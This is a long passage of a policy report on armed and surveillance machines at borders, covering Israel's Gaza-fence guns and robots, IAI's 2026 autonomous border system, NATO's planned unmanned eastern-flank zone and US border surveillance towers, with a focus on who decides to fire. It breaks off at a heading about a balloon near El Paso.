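| When contact fails, the gun | Who decides to fire | In a mass attack | On an ordinary night |
|---|---|---|---|
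| Shuts down | Nobody, until soldiers arrive | Gives no protection | A cable fault leaves a gap for a patrol to cover |
| Switches to a second link or control room | An operator | Stays useful if the gun itself survives | The usual procedure applies |
| Fires at whoever enters a zone | Software, unsupervised | May hit attackers, but also soldiers, civilians and captives | A cable fault can kill a farmer |

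The third option is attractive because of 7 October, but links mostly fail for ordinary reasons, such as a digger cutting a cable. If twenty guns each lost contact for one hour a month, the total would be 240 hours a year, or 3,600 hours in the fifteen years between the system's introduction and the attack. If one person came within range of each gun every ten hours, about 360 people would come within range with no operator watching, over a period that included one invasion. A designer could lower that number by enabling automatic fire only when many links fail together, which suggests an attack more strongly than a single fault does. But a power cut or a storm can also take down many links.

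Automatic fire would also have been less useful that day than it seems. It could not have helped a gun that a drone had already hit. Any surviving gun would soon have had both Israeli soldiers driving towards the fence and attackers driving captives back to Gaza in its range. Ynet reports that helicopter pilots spotted an army vehicle the attackers had stolen, but held their fire because kidnapped soldiers might be inside. A gun programmed to shoot at vehicles near the fence would have fired on such a vehicle regardless of who was inside.

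A commander could instead keep the guns under manual control and switch on automatic fire once he knows that an invasion has begun. At Nahal Oz, an officer on the spot knew within a minute or so, while the senior commands took hours to understand the scale. A fairly junior officer under rocket fire would therefore need the authority to make the switch, and the switch would have to work when much of the other equipment had failed. With automatic fire on and the link down, nobody could turn it off remotely.

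Safe shutdown seems the better rule for guns that can hit people, provided that the army plans to defend the fence while the guns are off. That plan needs a second link to the guns, a control room out of reach of the first assault, and soldiers who treat a gun's shutdown as an alarm and go to the stretch it covered. These measures require money and soldiers, and in the years before 2023 the guns were a reason to use fewer soldiers.

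### What Israel has done since

Israel has pursued parts of both lessons. The Irish Times' *Israel’s latest defence strategy sees move to secure border areas* (2025) describes the country's new strategy as stopping enemies from deploying near its borders at all. Ashkenazi had hoped that pictures could replace territorial depth, but the army now wants the depth itself. A wider zone gives soldiers more time to decide whether to shoot, but it also means that people whose homes or fields lie inside it live where soldiers may presume them hostile.

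Israel is also still building barriers. Calcalist's *Arrow developer IAI unveils new autonomous border defense system* reports a plan to spend about 5.5 billion shekels on a barrier along the border with Jordan, starting with 80 kilometres in the Jordan Valley. IAI's system, a network of drones and robots, is a response to the failures of 7 October.

Israel has continued to buy remotely fired guns. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that in 2026 the Defence Ministry agreed to pay the Israeli company Smart Shooter 6.7 million shekels for SMASH Hopper weapon stations, with delivery in the second half of the year and options worth another 7.9 million. The stations are meant mainly for the northern border, where Hezbollah attacks with small drones guided through fibre-optic cables. A Hopper weighs about 15 kilograms and fits on a post, a light vehicle or a robot, so an army can move or replace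 it far more easily than a gun in a concrete tower.

The Hopper scans for and detects targets automatically, while an operator controls it from a safe distance. It can fire at drones and at people on the ground, and its advertised uses include border security and "remote ambush". Neither the ministry nor the company appears to have said what the Hopper does when it loses contact with its operator.

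## Israel's armed border robots and drones

The guns on the Gaza fence stood in fixed towers, so Hamas knew where to send its drones. Israel has also patrolled that fence with ground robots since 2009, at first unarmed and later with a machine gun. In January 2026 Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned arms company, unveiled a system that would put armed robots and drones under a single control centre. IAI has shown the system to officials, but nobody appears to have bought it.

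### Guardium

Guardium was a small off-road vehicle with nine cameras, a microphone and a loudspeaker, but no weapon. The army chose it after an evaluation in 2005 and received the first batch by May 2008, according to Defense Update's *Guardium Autonomous Unmanned Ground Vehicle (UGV)*. The Times of Israel's *Remote patrol* reports that on the Gaza border, the vehicle drove a preprogrammed route by itself while a soldier in a control room watched the video. She took over with a steering wheel and pedals if she wanted to stop or see something up close.

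The army had stopped routine patrols along the southern part of the fence because soldiers could be ambushed there, so Guardium patrolled it instead. In its first week, Guardium set off a mine, which damaged it but killed nobody.

Guardium's operators could only warn people and call for soldiers. In one case described by Israel's military (IDF, 2012), the cameras showed someone approaching the fence, the operators ordered the person to freeze, and ground forces soon arrived. The operators trained for four months and then watched their screens in six-hour shifts. That is a long time to stay alert, given that South Korean soldiers watching the old fence cameras had to rotate every 20 minutes.

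In 2012 the army expected to replace Guardium within two years with a Ford F-350 truck with a weapon on top. The trucks entered service only in February 2016, unarmed and remotely driven, according to The Jewish Press (2016). The Jerusalem Post's *IDF expects UGVs, robots to play ever greater roles in combat* reported that, around 2015, the army said a human operator would always take part in decisions to fire for the coming decade. That decade is over, and the army does not appear to have renewed the commitment.

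### Jaguar

The army put a gun on the Jaguar, a six-wheeled robot it presented in April 2021. Soldiers set a destination and the robot drives there by itself, steering around obstacles, according to the IDF's *‘Jaguar’* (2021). Shephard's *Jaguar prowls into action* reports that soldiers control the 7.62-millimetre machine gun from a remote command post, so the Jaguar has a human in the loop. The military told Shephard that it was using the robot on the Gaza border and would add sensors and weapons after an operational evaluation. It does not appear to have published the results or said whether a Jaguar has ever fired at anyone.

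A gun on a robot can give its operator more time to decide whether to shoot than a gun on a tower. If she can't tell whether a man near the fence is holding a spade or a rifle, she can drive the robot closer, speak to him through its loudspeaker and wait. If he turns out to be a gunman, the army may lose only the robot. This advantage disappears if her orders allow her to shoot people to protect the robot.

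A Jaguar can destroy itself if an enemy captures it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New semi-autonomous robot to be deployed to Gaza border*, it can also send its position to a drone for an attack from the air. It is not publicly known whether a soldier or the software triggers the self-destruct. This could determine whether a teenager inspecting a broken-down robot is killed.

Moving the gun from a tower to a roaming robot also meant replacing the fibre-optic cable with a radio link, which hills can block and an enemy can jam. The robot's behaviour when it loses the link therefore matters more, but the army does not appear to have said what the Jaguar's gun does then.

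In September 2021 IAI showed a larger relative, the REX MKII, which can carry two machine guns and is controlled by an operator with a tablet. Rani Avni, deputy head of IAI's autonomous systems division, said IAI could make the weapon autonomous too, but "the maturity of the system or the user is not there yet". IAI was not offering customers that option, according to Israel Hayom's *IAI unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders* (2021). Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch objected that nobody could trust such weapons to tell combatants from civilians, and that machines cannot understand the value of human life. Avni's reservation, like the fears of the Super aEgis II's buyers, could fade as the technology matures, but Docherty's second objection would remain.

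### Following one man through the 2026 system

An earlier IAI border patrol system paired its RoBattle ground robot with a drone. The 2026 system is much larger, and IAI presents it as a response to 7 October. IAI's *Iron Perimeter* seems to describe the same system.

The table shows what would happen if a man 2 kilometres away walked towards the border at night. It includes only the steps that IAI or the press reports describe.

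| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Ground radar, a camera, a drone or a satellite registers him | Software |
| 2. Look closer | A scout drone follows him by radar, even in fog | The drone, but IAI has not said who sends it |
| 3. Combine | The central system merges the reports into one picture | Software |
| 4. Judge | AI agents identify his activity as hostile | Software |
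| 5. Recommend | The agents propose a lethal or non-lethal response | Software, to a human operator |
| 6. Approve | Not disclosed | IAI has not said whether the weapons must wait for the operator |
| 7. Fire | An armed drone or ground robot can shoot him | Not disclosed |

IAI's public account of human control therefore ends at step 5. Globes' *Israel Aerospace unveils border protection system* mentions both the "independent and rapid operation" of lethal weapons and a soldier who controls the system remotely. Lebanon24, relaying a report in the magazine Israel Defense, likewise describes weapons that work independently and a remote human operator. Both descriptions would fit a human in the loop or on the loop.

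The best evidence for a human in the loop comes from a related product, the Fire Storm 250, a drone armed with a machine gun and built for American and other customers. IAI bases it on the APUS 60, the same quadcopter that serves as the border system's armed drone. The Fire Storm's operator keeps full control of targeting and firing, according to Defence Blog's *Israel’s IAI showcases machine gun-equipped drone*. IAI may well have kept this arrangement for the border, but supervising many machines with a small team is a different job from operating one drone.

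The company has been clearer about its counter-drone system, Swarm Guard. Shafaq News' *Israel, Iran to expand military use of AI* reports, citing the newspaper Maariv, that the system suggests responses and leaves the final decision to operators. It is odd to give this assurance for a system that shoots at drones, where the case for automatic fire is strongest, but not for one that can shoot people.

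Step 4 changes the operator's job even if the operator approves every shot. On the Gaza fence, a lookout made the first judgement about a man herself, and she needed a reason to suspect him. In IAI's system, the software produces the first assessment and sends it to the operator with a proposed response, so the operator needs a reason to disagree.

### The radar and the clock

The scout drone uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes from many points along the flight path into one detailed image. It works in fog and darkness, but the basic method assumes that the scene keeps still. A man walking towards the radar appears in the wrong place, shifted by roughly

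distance to the man × his speed / the drone's speed.

If the man is 2 kilometres away and walking at 1.5 metres per second while the drone flies at 25, the radar image can place him 120 metres from his true position. Engineers can correct for this with a separate mode for moving objects, and IAI may do so. If the correction fails, the armed drone could fly to the wrong spot and find a shepherd there. Even a perfect radar image doesn't show a face, uniform or raised hands, so somebody still has to look at the man through a camera.

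IAI advertises speed above all. It promises to neutralise targets "within seconds" and says it designed its autonomous combat systems in general to minimise decision-making time. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 50 seconds to cover a kilometre, so it could act within seconds only if it were already close. At that range, the operator's thinking time is probably the longest delay left to cut.

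The company also wants to stop intruders long before they reach the border. The man in the example needs 22 minutes to walk to the fence. An early attack would take away most of that time, when he has only walked through his own country.

Reviewing each alert is harder during a mass attack. Suppose three operators receive thirty alerts at once, about the number of places where Hamas broke through the Gaza fence. If they divide the alerts equally and spend 30 seconds on each, the last ones wait four and a half minutes. A commander would be tempted to let the software respond to some of them.

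### What the demonstrations showed

IAI says the system withstood a series of tests simulating complex border attacks, Calcalist reports. IAI held the demonstrations for the defence establishment and political leaders, according to Ynet's *Autonomous vehicles, drones and light aircraft*, and has not named an outside tester. Globes writes that the system has impressed foreign customers, so IAI had a commercial reason to show it at its best.

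IAI has mentioned only one measurement, the time from detection to interception, which it said fell significantly. It published neither the times nor what it compared them with. The source of the reduction matters because it may have come from giving the operator less time to look at the screen rather than from a faster radar. IAI has not disclosed how many runs it held, how many failed, how often the software raised false alarms, or whether the scenarios included civilians.

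Reports disagree on whether the demonstration included a light aircraft developed with the American company L3Harris. Ynet lists it among the systems demonstrated, while Calcalist writes that IAI plans to add it. It is also unclear whether the armed drone fired live ammunition in flight. Janes reported that live demonstrations of the Fire Storm 250 would take place in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. In the US government's calendar that means April to June, months after IAI announced its success, although the border version may have been further along.

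Globes calls the shorter response times "proven operationally", which would normally mean proven in real operations. An IAI executive said in a statement quoted by Janes that the company's robots have worked in war, but the tasks mentioned (clearing paths, placing bridges and dealing with explosives) do not involve telling an intruder from a shepherd.

Officials may have seen figures that the public has not, and the company has a fair reason to keep its scenarios secret, since an attacker could study them. But an attacker would gain little from knowing whether a human must approve each shot.

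Elbit Systems, a rival Israeli company, has published slightly more about its own border system. The company's *Magen Kedem* describes a two-week demonstration, with a different scenario each day, in which one operator managed the combined picture. The system can "recommend or initiate responses", and final decisions depend on its configuration as well as on commanders. A response might only mean sending a drone to look, but a buyer could apparently choose how much the software does on its own, as with the modes of the Super aEgis II.

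### What an outside reviewer would need

To accept IAI's claim, a reviewer would need:

- the test plan, with a definition of success written beforehand, and the results of every run, including failures
- the time each step took, with the operator's share shown separately, and the existing system's times in the same scenarios
- runs with farmers, smugglers, lost children and Israeli soldiers in the area, and a count of how many the software called hostile and how many of those mistakes the operators caught
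- a log of who or what gave each command to fire, and access to the wiring and code to check whether the weapons can fire without an operator
- runs with jammed radio links, false satellite positions, and attacks on the control centre and the drones' launch sites
- scenarios that somebody outside IAI chose and kept from the operators
- enough runs for a clean record to mean something

Israel's State Comptroller's office, which audits the military, could examine this material without publishing it. In *איומי סייבר על מערכות ביטחוניות בלתי מאוישות* (2026), four of its officials propose a framework for auditing cyber threats to uncrewed defence systems. A review of IAI's system would have to cover much more than cyber threats, but the office would be a sensible place to start if the army decided to buy the system.

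### Orders since January 2026

In January, Israel Defense reported that the purchase of IAI's system, which would focus on the borders with Egypt and Jordan, was still undecided. Neither IAI nor the Defence Ministry appears to have announced an order, field trial or deployment since.

Another programme has got further. Ondas (2026), an American drone company, announced on 4 March that its subsidiary Airobotics had received a first order, worth $20 million, for the initial stage of a border system with thousands of drones. The drones would launch and coordinate autonomously, watch the border and act against threats on the ground and in the air. Ondas has not said who would approve an attack. It calls the customer only a major government entity, but Rojkes Dombe (2026), in *Israel's Ministry of Defense Pivots to Autonomous Drone Swarms for Border Security*, identifies the customer as Israel's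 Defence Ministry. The Jerusalem Post's *Ondas selected to develop low cost attack drones for IDF* reports that Ondas also won a ministry tender in August to develop attack drones for the army, though not specifically for borders.

The Israeli army already uses armed quadcopters in Gaza. *Lethal Precision Without Accountability* (Syed, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports the argument that such precise weapons could reduce harm to civilians, but says the army's operations there have raised serious concerns about civilian casualties. Any review of an armed border drone should include the army's record in Gaza.

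Israel is so far relying mainly on a barrier and soldiers along its border with Jordan. The defence ministry's director general says the border's defence begins with those two, in Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Construction on Eastern Border Security Barrier Begins*. The army is also reopening old outposts with radar towers and cameras. Because it is short of soldiers, it has formed a division of volunteers aged 40 to 60, according to Haber.ba's *Bunkeri, utvrđenja i nove jedinice*, which cites Ynet. Robots have an unarmed role in building the barrier. In April, Ondas announced a $10 million order to clear minefields with ground robots and mapping drones, according to Elmas (2026) in *Ondas wins $10m tender to clear mines in Israel*. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu toured the construction in October and said there were plans for dealing with drones, but declined to elaborate,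 according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu on Jordan border*.

On this border, the army is preparing for a coordinated mass raid by groups linked to Iran, but the everyday problem is smuggling. Israeli forces seized 263 weapons there in 2025, up from 129 the year before. A man carrying rifles across at night may be a smuggler who doesn't plan to shoot anyone, and software that detects armed people would have trouble distinguishing him from the first raider.

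## NATO's planned unmanned zone on its eastern border

Under its Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI), NATO plans a belt along the borders with Russia and Belarus where sensors, drones and ground robots would be the first to meet a Russian attack. NATO wants to link the sensors and weapons of at least eight countries, each with its own rules, whereas Israel's border systems each belong to one army, which can decide for itself when its weapons may fire. The belt does not exist yet, but some of its equipment and an early version of its data network do.

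The US Army's command in Europe first presented the idea in July 2025, according to Army Times (2025). Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led its development, told Manea (2026) that he expects Russia to be able to mass troops on the border faster than NATO within about two years of a ceasefire in Ukraine, seize some land and use nuclear threats to keep it. Taking land back is very difficult, so NATO wants to stop the attackers at the border.

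Rosenberg describes three layers. In the first, sensors on the ground and in the air find the attackers. In the second, cheap attack drones and bomber drones disrupt them. In the third, artillery, missiles and longer-range drones destroy what is left. NATO would hold its soldiers in reserve for manoeuvre, which ground robots still do badly.

Officials have not decided how wide the belt should be or exactly where it should lie. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American campaign group, writes that NATO could extend it east before a crisis "as authorities change". If the first line is well inside NATO territory, this might only mean moving it closer to the border. But Brigadier General Jamie Murray of the Estonian Division told Defense News that once deterrence had failed, the zone where drones attack anything that moves could be on the Russian side.

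### What is planned, tried and in service

| Part | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unmanned belt | Planned, with the width undecided |
| Shared data network | Running for tests and exercises, still in development |
| Joint counter-drone capability | First version due in 2027 |
| Sensor in one country, weapon in another | First full test planned for 2026, no result announced |
| MEROPS interceptor drones | In service in Romania, also sent to Poland |
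| Ditches, bunkers and other barriers | National projects in Poland and the Baltic states |

In January 2026, a German newspaper reported that NATO hoped to have the whole system working by the end of 2027. Officials gave a narrower goal in December, an initial capability against drones in 2027, according to Adamowski (2026) in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*. myportal.gr's *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα* lists the first eight countries as Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria. NATO's land command gave no dates for individual sites in Latvia, according to Teige (2026) in *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense*.

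An initial capability against drones could arrive on time without any armed ground robots, and without weapons that attack people.

### The data network

NATO's present data sharing works like a telephone switchboard, with a separate connection for every pair of systems, according to participants in a June 2026 test. The new network is more like a radio channel that everyone can tune in to (Stars and Stripes, 2026), but each country keeps its data in its own cloud and controls what it releases. In the test, engineers received Lithuanian radar data and sent it to Finnish equipment of the kind platoon leaders would use. By the end of that week, six countries had joined the United States on the network.

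UA.News' *NATO develops eastern flank target-engagement data network* reports that in November, a team in Romania combined data from three radars from different manufacturers into one national air picture in about four days, without modifying the equipment. As with ROBORDER, this doesn't show how often the merged picture was accurate.

The planners want speed as well as a shared picture. *NATO's AI 'Kill Web' on its eastern flank* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes internal papers that the German tabloid BILD obtained. Until now, a drone would report a target to headquarters, analysts would check it, and an order to fire would go back down the chain. The "kill web" in the papers is a network of sensors and weapons that would shorten this process. Sending the data faster would save time without weakening human judgement, but leaving out the analysts would remove a human check on targets.

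Major General Christopher Norrie, acting commander of US Army Europe and Africa, said in December that AI could help generate thousands of options for attacking targets. He wants "one kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank" (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*).

### The trials

The trials began in Lithuania in September 2025, when German forces used ground robots and counter-drone systems in their operations. A trial in Finland in December focused on connections between systems. Brigadier Chris Gent of NATO's land command described both to Defense News, but NATO does not appear to have published measured results for either.

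Latvia hosted the largest trials of 2026:

- **May:** a Latvian brigade tried out ground robots in the exercise Crystal Arrow, and the organisers linked sensors and effectors within Latvia.
- **August:** more than 1,000 people from 25 NATO countries and Ukraine took part in a counter-drone test. It moved from separate counter-drone teams to several working together, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *JATEC’s Ukrainian experts advise NATO on countering drones*.
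- **October:** a two-week series that ended with an event called NATO FUSE combined tests of the data network, of shared targeting and of counter-drone defences.

Cazalet (2026) visited the last of these trials for *Destroying 9 million drones a year*. An American general told reporters that the targeting strand should give commanders "timely, trusted, and traceable options". If "traceable" means that an operator can see which sensor made a detection and when, that would help a great deal. The public accounts of the trials do not cover how often the systems missed a drone or mistook something else for one. They show that NATO can bring many manufacturers' equipment together on a range, which is an achievement, but not that the combined system can tell an attacker from a local resident.

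NATO has also tested most parts of a cross-border attack separately. Besides the transfer of radar data from Lithuania to Finland, there was a 2025 trial in which drones flew between Estonia and Latvia, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. DVIDS's *Dynamic Front 26* (2026) describes a simulation in which a Romanian brigade passed fire missions to a Spanish rocket-launcher battalion with platoons in Spain, more than 1,500 miles away.

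Gent said in May that NATO wanted to put the parts together by the end of 2026, with at least two countries passing data from sensor to weapon (Rozouvan, 2026, *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*). NATO does not appear to have announced that this test has taken place.

### A sensor in one country and a weapon in another

Suppose a tower in country A detects a vehicle that has crossed from Belarus at night. The nearest weapon is an armed drone 8 kilometres away in country B, whose operator follows B's rules of engagement. The two governments and their officers then have several decisions to make:

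| Decision | Who makes it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release the tower's data | A | A sends a position and the label "hostile" but keeps the video secret |
| Let an armed foreign drone enter | A | A's permission covers unarmed flights only |
| Fire | B's operator and commander | A's rules accept the sensor's label, but B's require a person to identify the vehicle |
| Stop the attack | B's operator | A's police recognise the vehicle but cannot reach the operator |
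| Investigate afterwards | Both | A has the sensor recordings and B has the firing log |

Gent told Defense News that NATO countries still differ on whether autonomous sensors may fire weapons. This matters if a tower in country A detects a target and country B operates the drone that would attack it. If B's rules are stricter, its operator will ask for video or use the drone's own camera, and the attack may come later than A wants. If B's rules are looser, its drone might fire on A's soil because of a label from A's tower, with nobody approving the target, even though A forbids its own forces to do this. A would then have a kind of weapon it had rejected, without either government changing its rules.

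The obvious remedy is to apply the stricter rule whenever two countries are involved. A could attach a condition to its data, for example that nobody may use a track for firing until a person has identified the target. B's software would then have to block the shot until the operator confirmed the target, and A would need a way to check this.

The number of agreements is manageable, since only five of the 28 possible pairs among the first eight countries share a land border. Long-range weapons would require more agreements, and so do foreign troops. Euronews (2026) reports that Germany plans to station about 4,800 soldiers permanently in Lithuania by 2027, at a base some 30 kilometres from Belarus. A German operator there could receive a track from a Lithuanian sensor and face the same conflict of rules even if no drone crossed a border between allies.

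Agreeing on permissions in advance would also save time. At 40 metres per second, B's drone needs 200 seconds to fly 8 kilometres. During the flight, A's duty officer can confirm that it may enter and B's commander can look at the tower's video. If the operator then takes 30 seconds to look through the drone's camera, the attack takes just under four minutes. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance writes that the time from detection to strike on the eastern flank has fallen to as little as three to five minutes. So a human check can fit into that period if the officers don't have to negotiate first.

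**Liability.** Suppose the vehicle belonged to a farmer, and the drone killed him. B's operator fired, but A's tower classified him as hostile and A let the drone in. Each government could blame the other, and each would hold only part of the evidence. Allies are willing to join the network because each controls its own data, but that control would make the death harder to investigate. Before connecting any weapons, the two countries could agree to exchange all recordings after a shooting and decide which of them would compensate a victim's family first. There seems to be no public agreement of this kind for the EFDI.

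### Who decides, according to the officials

General Thomas Lowin, deputy chief of staff for operations at NATO's land command, said that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility", according to AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026). ZDFheute's *Roboter statt Schützengraben?* reports that he also said there should be no weapons without a human decision.

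Major Ben Schiff, the US Army's product manager for the data network, wants to automate the boring parts of flying, such as circling in search of targets. "So the humans are deciding what the drone does," he said in TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders*. He said they need not fly it, because NATO doesn't have a million pilots. Antena 3's *Planul NATO pentru un câmp de luptă „infestat” de drone* reports Schiff as saying that a human decides which target the drone hits.

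Schiff's version is more specific and describes a human in the loop. Lowin's wording would also fit a commander who approves attacks within a set area and period, for example on every vehicle moving west through a 10-kilometre strip between midnight and six in the morning. The commander would be responsible for that order, but an autonomous weapon could select and attack a van in the strip before anyone had judged whether it carried soldiers or civilians.

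Lowin may well have meant approval of each target. But Gent's remark suggests that at least some allies would permit more autonomy than that, since otherwise they would have little to disagree about. Rosenberg listed "autonomy authorities" among the gaps that NATO still has to close. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets, and that other NATO countries are debating similar changes. Blick's *Nato setzt auf Roboter an der Ostflanke* points out that the member states are mainly responsible for carrying out the plan, so neither officer's statement determines what a Polish or Finnish operator may do.

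Schiff's point about pilots is a good argument for automating flight, but not for automating target approval, which takes far fewer people. Flying 1,000 drones by hand would take 1,000 pilots at a time. If each drone found one possible target during a ten-hour flight and an operator needed two minutes to check each target, the checks would take about 33 hours in total. Four operators could do them during the flight if the targets came at an even pace.

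If 200 of the drones found targets within the same five minutes of an attack, NATO would need 80 operators to check them all in that time. Eight armies could keep 80 trained people ready, although tired operators may approve whatever the software proposes. Jamming is a harder problem, because it could cut off the operators just when the targets appear. Commanders will probably want approval to cover an area and a period, because the drones could then continue without a link to the operators.

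Outsiders could hold NATO to a promise of human control if NATO stated whether an operator has to see each target before a weapon fires, whether this also applies to people and crewed vehicles during an invasion, and what the drones do when they lose contact. NATO could publish this without revealing where its sensors are.

### Stray drones in peacetime

The counter-drone part of the network will require its first real decisions before any invasion, because drones from the war in Ukraine already cross the border. Romania counted 39 incursions between January and early December 2026, up from nine in all of 2025, according to Antena 3's *Comandantul trupelor americane din Europa laudă România și o dă ca exemplu* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Buzzkill* notes that military drones enter from Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, so a drone detected crossing the border may belong to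 a partner.

Governments have become more willing to shoot down drones. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that Lithuania has authorised its forces to bring drones down in peacetime. Romania shot down three suspected Russian drones in three days in July 2026. According to The Defence Blog's *NATO tests drone interception systems in Latvia*, a French fighter destroyed a drone over Latvia. One ally can therefore already fire weapons in another's airspace, though in this case a pilot was there to see the target.

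Both letting a drone fly on and shooting it down can endanger people on the ground. In May 2026, a drone crashed into the roof of a ten-storey building in the Romanian city of Galati and exploded, injuring a 14-year-old and his mother. Gent pointed out that a drone that is shot down also has to land somewhere. At the October trials in Latvia, Cazalet photographed a thermal image of a target drone that kept gliding after an interceptor had hit it. If a drone hit at an altitude of 1,000 metres glides five metres forward for every metre it falls, it lands 5 kilometres away, possibly in a town or a neighbouring country. An operator deciding whether to fire therefore needs a map of the houses ahead of the drone as well as its track, and the neighbouring country's permission may matter even if the weapon never crosses the border.

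Romania's MEROPS interceptors use AI to identify and intercept drones even under jamming, according to HotNews.ro's *Comandantul Armatei SUA din Europa dă exemplu ce a făcut Armata Română*. This makes them useful against an attack, but if jamming cuts the link completely, an operator who notices that the target is a light aircraft cannot call the interceptor back. In peacetime, a force usually has time to check the target with a camera before launching. A drone detected 20 kilometres away and approaching at 50 metres per second, for example, takes 400 seconds to arrive.

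### People who live near the border

Deutschlandfunk's *Aufrüstung* (2026) reports that Lowin said the automated zone would be largely empty of people. Today people live and farm near these borders, and migrants cross from Belarus. NATO does not appear to have said whether residents would have to leave, who would order them to, or how the drones would respond to anyone who stayed. If the software treats everyone in the zone as an attacker, those most at risk will be people who were too old, ill or unwilling to leave.

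A government could run the sensors and unarmed drones all year and keep the armed ones in storage until it had evacuated residents. Lowin's plan already includes weapons and ammunition depots for the zone, according to Bondarieva and Tyshchenko in *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus*. But Rosenberg designed the EFDI to stop a fast surprise attack, and an evacuation can take days. If the armed drones have to work from the first hour, people will still be at home, and their main protection would then be an operator who checks each target on the ground.

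## Surveillance towers and counter-drone lasers on the US-Mexico border

NATO's belt is still mostly a plan, while US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, already has hundreds of surveillance towers in service. The towers are unarmed, but in February 2026 US agencies twice fired a laser over the Texas border, first at what was apparently a party balloon and then at one of CBP's own drones.

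### How the towers find people

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment*, published in June 2026, gives the number of towers in service as 803 in some places and 830 in another. The lower figure is probably right, because 803 plus the 1,497 new towers planned by Customs and Border Protection (CBP) equals the 2,300 that CBP wants by March 2034.

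More than 350 of the towers come from the defence company Anduril. The standard model is about 10 metres tall and has radar and day and night cameras. According to the federal programme description in HigherGov's *CBP*, software on the tower detects, identifies and tracks people or vehicles, then alerts agents through a web page or phone app, so they do not need to watch the video.

This saves a lot of tedious work, but if the software mistakes a group of people for cattle, no agent has a reason to open the video.

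The newer towers see much farther. The ranges below come from Defense Daily, ExecutiveBiz's *CBP Buys Over 200 Anduril Extended Range Sentry Towers in $363M Deal* and FedScoop's *New AI-powered surveillance towers are coming to the southern border*:

| Tower | Stated range |
|---|---|
| Standard Anduril tower | 2.4 km for people, over 4 km for vehicles |
| Older fixed tower | Up to 10 km |
| Longer-range Anduril tower | Over 8 km, or up to 12 km with an operator's help |
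| New General Dynamics tower | Up to 13 km in tests, depending on terrain |

A tower that can detect people 8 kilometres away instead of 2.4 covers about eleven times the area. It gives agents more warning, but if people and animals are spread evenly, it also produces about eleven times as many alerts, some of them a long drive away.

Michael Wagner of General Dynamics told FedScoop that the new towers' software sorts objects into cars, people, animals and other things, and that another layer combines data from several towers into one picture for the control centre. The company hopes the software will eventually recognise whether somebody is carrying a weapon or a large backpack.

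### What the audits and tests show

CBP's three main requirements for the towers cover detection, availability and data transmission. GAO reports that the older towers met all three, but gives no detection or false-alarm rate. It also found that the programme had operated since 2022 without an approved baseline, the document that sets a programme's cost, schedule and performance goals.

GovTech, citing internal Border Patrol memos, reported that more than 30% of the camera towers were out of order in 2024. CBP officials told GAO that the towers' availability had improved since February 2025 because of spare parts and new equipment.

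GovTech also describes a study funded by the Department of Homeland Security that found "strong evidence" that one group of fixed towers had lowered the number of people agents caught. One official said that people often walked around the towers. If so, the towers may have moved crossings elsewhere without preventing them, and the number of arrests is a poor measure of how well the towers detect people. Reason (2024) noted that GAO has repeatedly urged the Border Patrol to develop better performance measures.

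The 2025 law that funds the expansion requires software that detects, identifies, classifies and tracks in real time, according to *Autonomous surveillance towers certified for U.S. border monitoring by GDIT* (Taylor, 2026). That definition sets no accuracy threshold. FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* reports that CBP's commissioner, Rodney Scott, told Congress in April 2026 that four vendors had passed an "autonomy test" and would face a second one. Agents and outside validators take part in the testing, and IAI has not said as much about its own demonstrations. But CBP does not appear to have published the pass mark.

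### Deaths within range

*The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), an MIT Technology Review investigation, describes José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico within range of three towers on 8 April 2024. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), landfill workers saw him before the Border Patrol did. He was later found dead of exposure about 110 metres from the nearest tower.

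The reporters compared nearly 4,000 places where human remains were found with the locations of nearly 600 towers. More than 1,050 people died within a tower's advertised range between 2015 and early 2026, over 110 of them near Anduril towers built since 2021.

These figures do not give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many people crossed the same areas and did set off an alert. Uno TV's *EE. UU. gasta miles de millones en vigilancia fronteriza* also notes that the towers' installation dates are approximate. Terrain can block a tower's view, in some cases reducing it to only 10% of its nominal area, but most of the deaths were not in blind spots. Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident nearby does not mean a tower missed a detection.

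The company is right about that, but an alert helps a person dying of heat only if someone responds to it. Agents said there were too few of them to respond to every alert. Defense One (2026) reports that GAO has found for years that staffing is falling behind the growing number of sensors. Several agents also estimated that in the early years the towers missed 10 to 15% of the events they should have caught.

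CBP could find out which failure was more common by checking the towers' recordings and alert logs for each death, as South Korea's Joint Chiefs did for the swimmer. According to *Media Monitor*, the Border Patrol does not formally investigate whether its surveillance should have detected people who died.

### Robot dogs

Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, has also tested robot dogs. An article published by York University describes them as four-legged machines with cameras and sensors that would join the drones and towers. A dog could walk into a gully that a tower can't see and show an agent whether what seemed to be cattle were people.

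The announced robot dogs were for surveillance, but if they can carry cameras, they can probably carry guns too. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots, and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse. Ghost Robotics, which made the dogs in Homeland Security's trials, did not sign. A maker's promise does not bind the agency that buys the robot, so a ban on arming the dogs would be more reliable if it applied to CBP itself.

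### A balloon near El Paso

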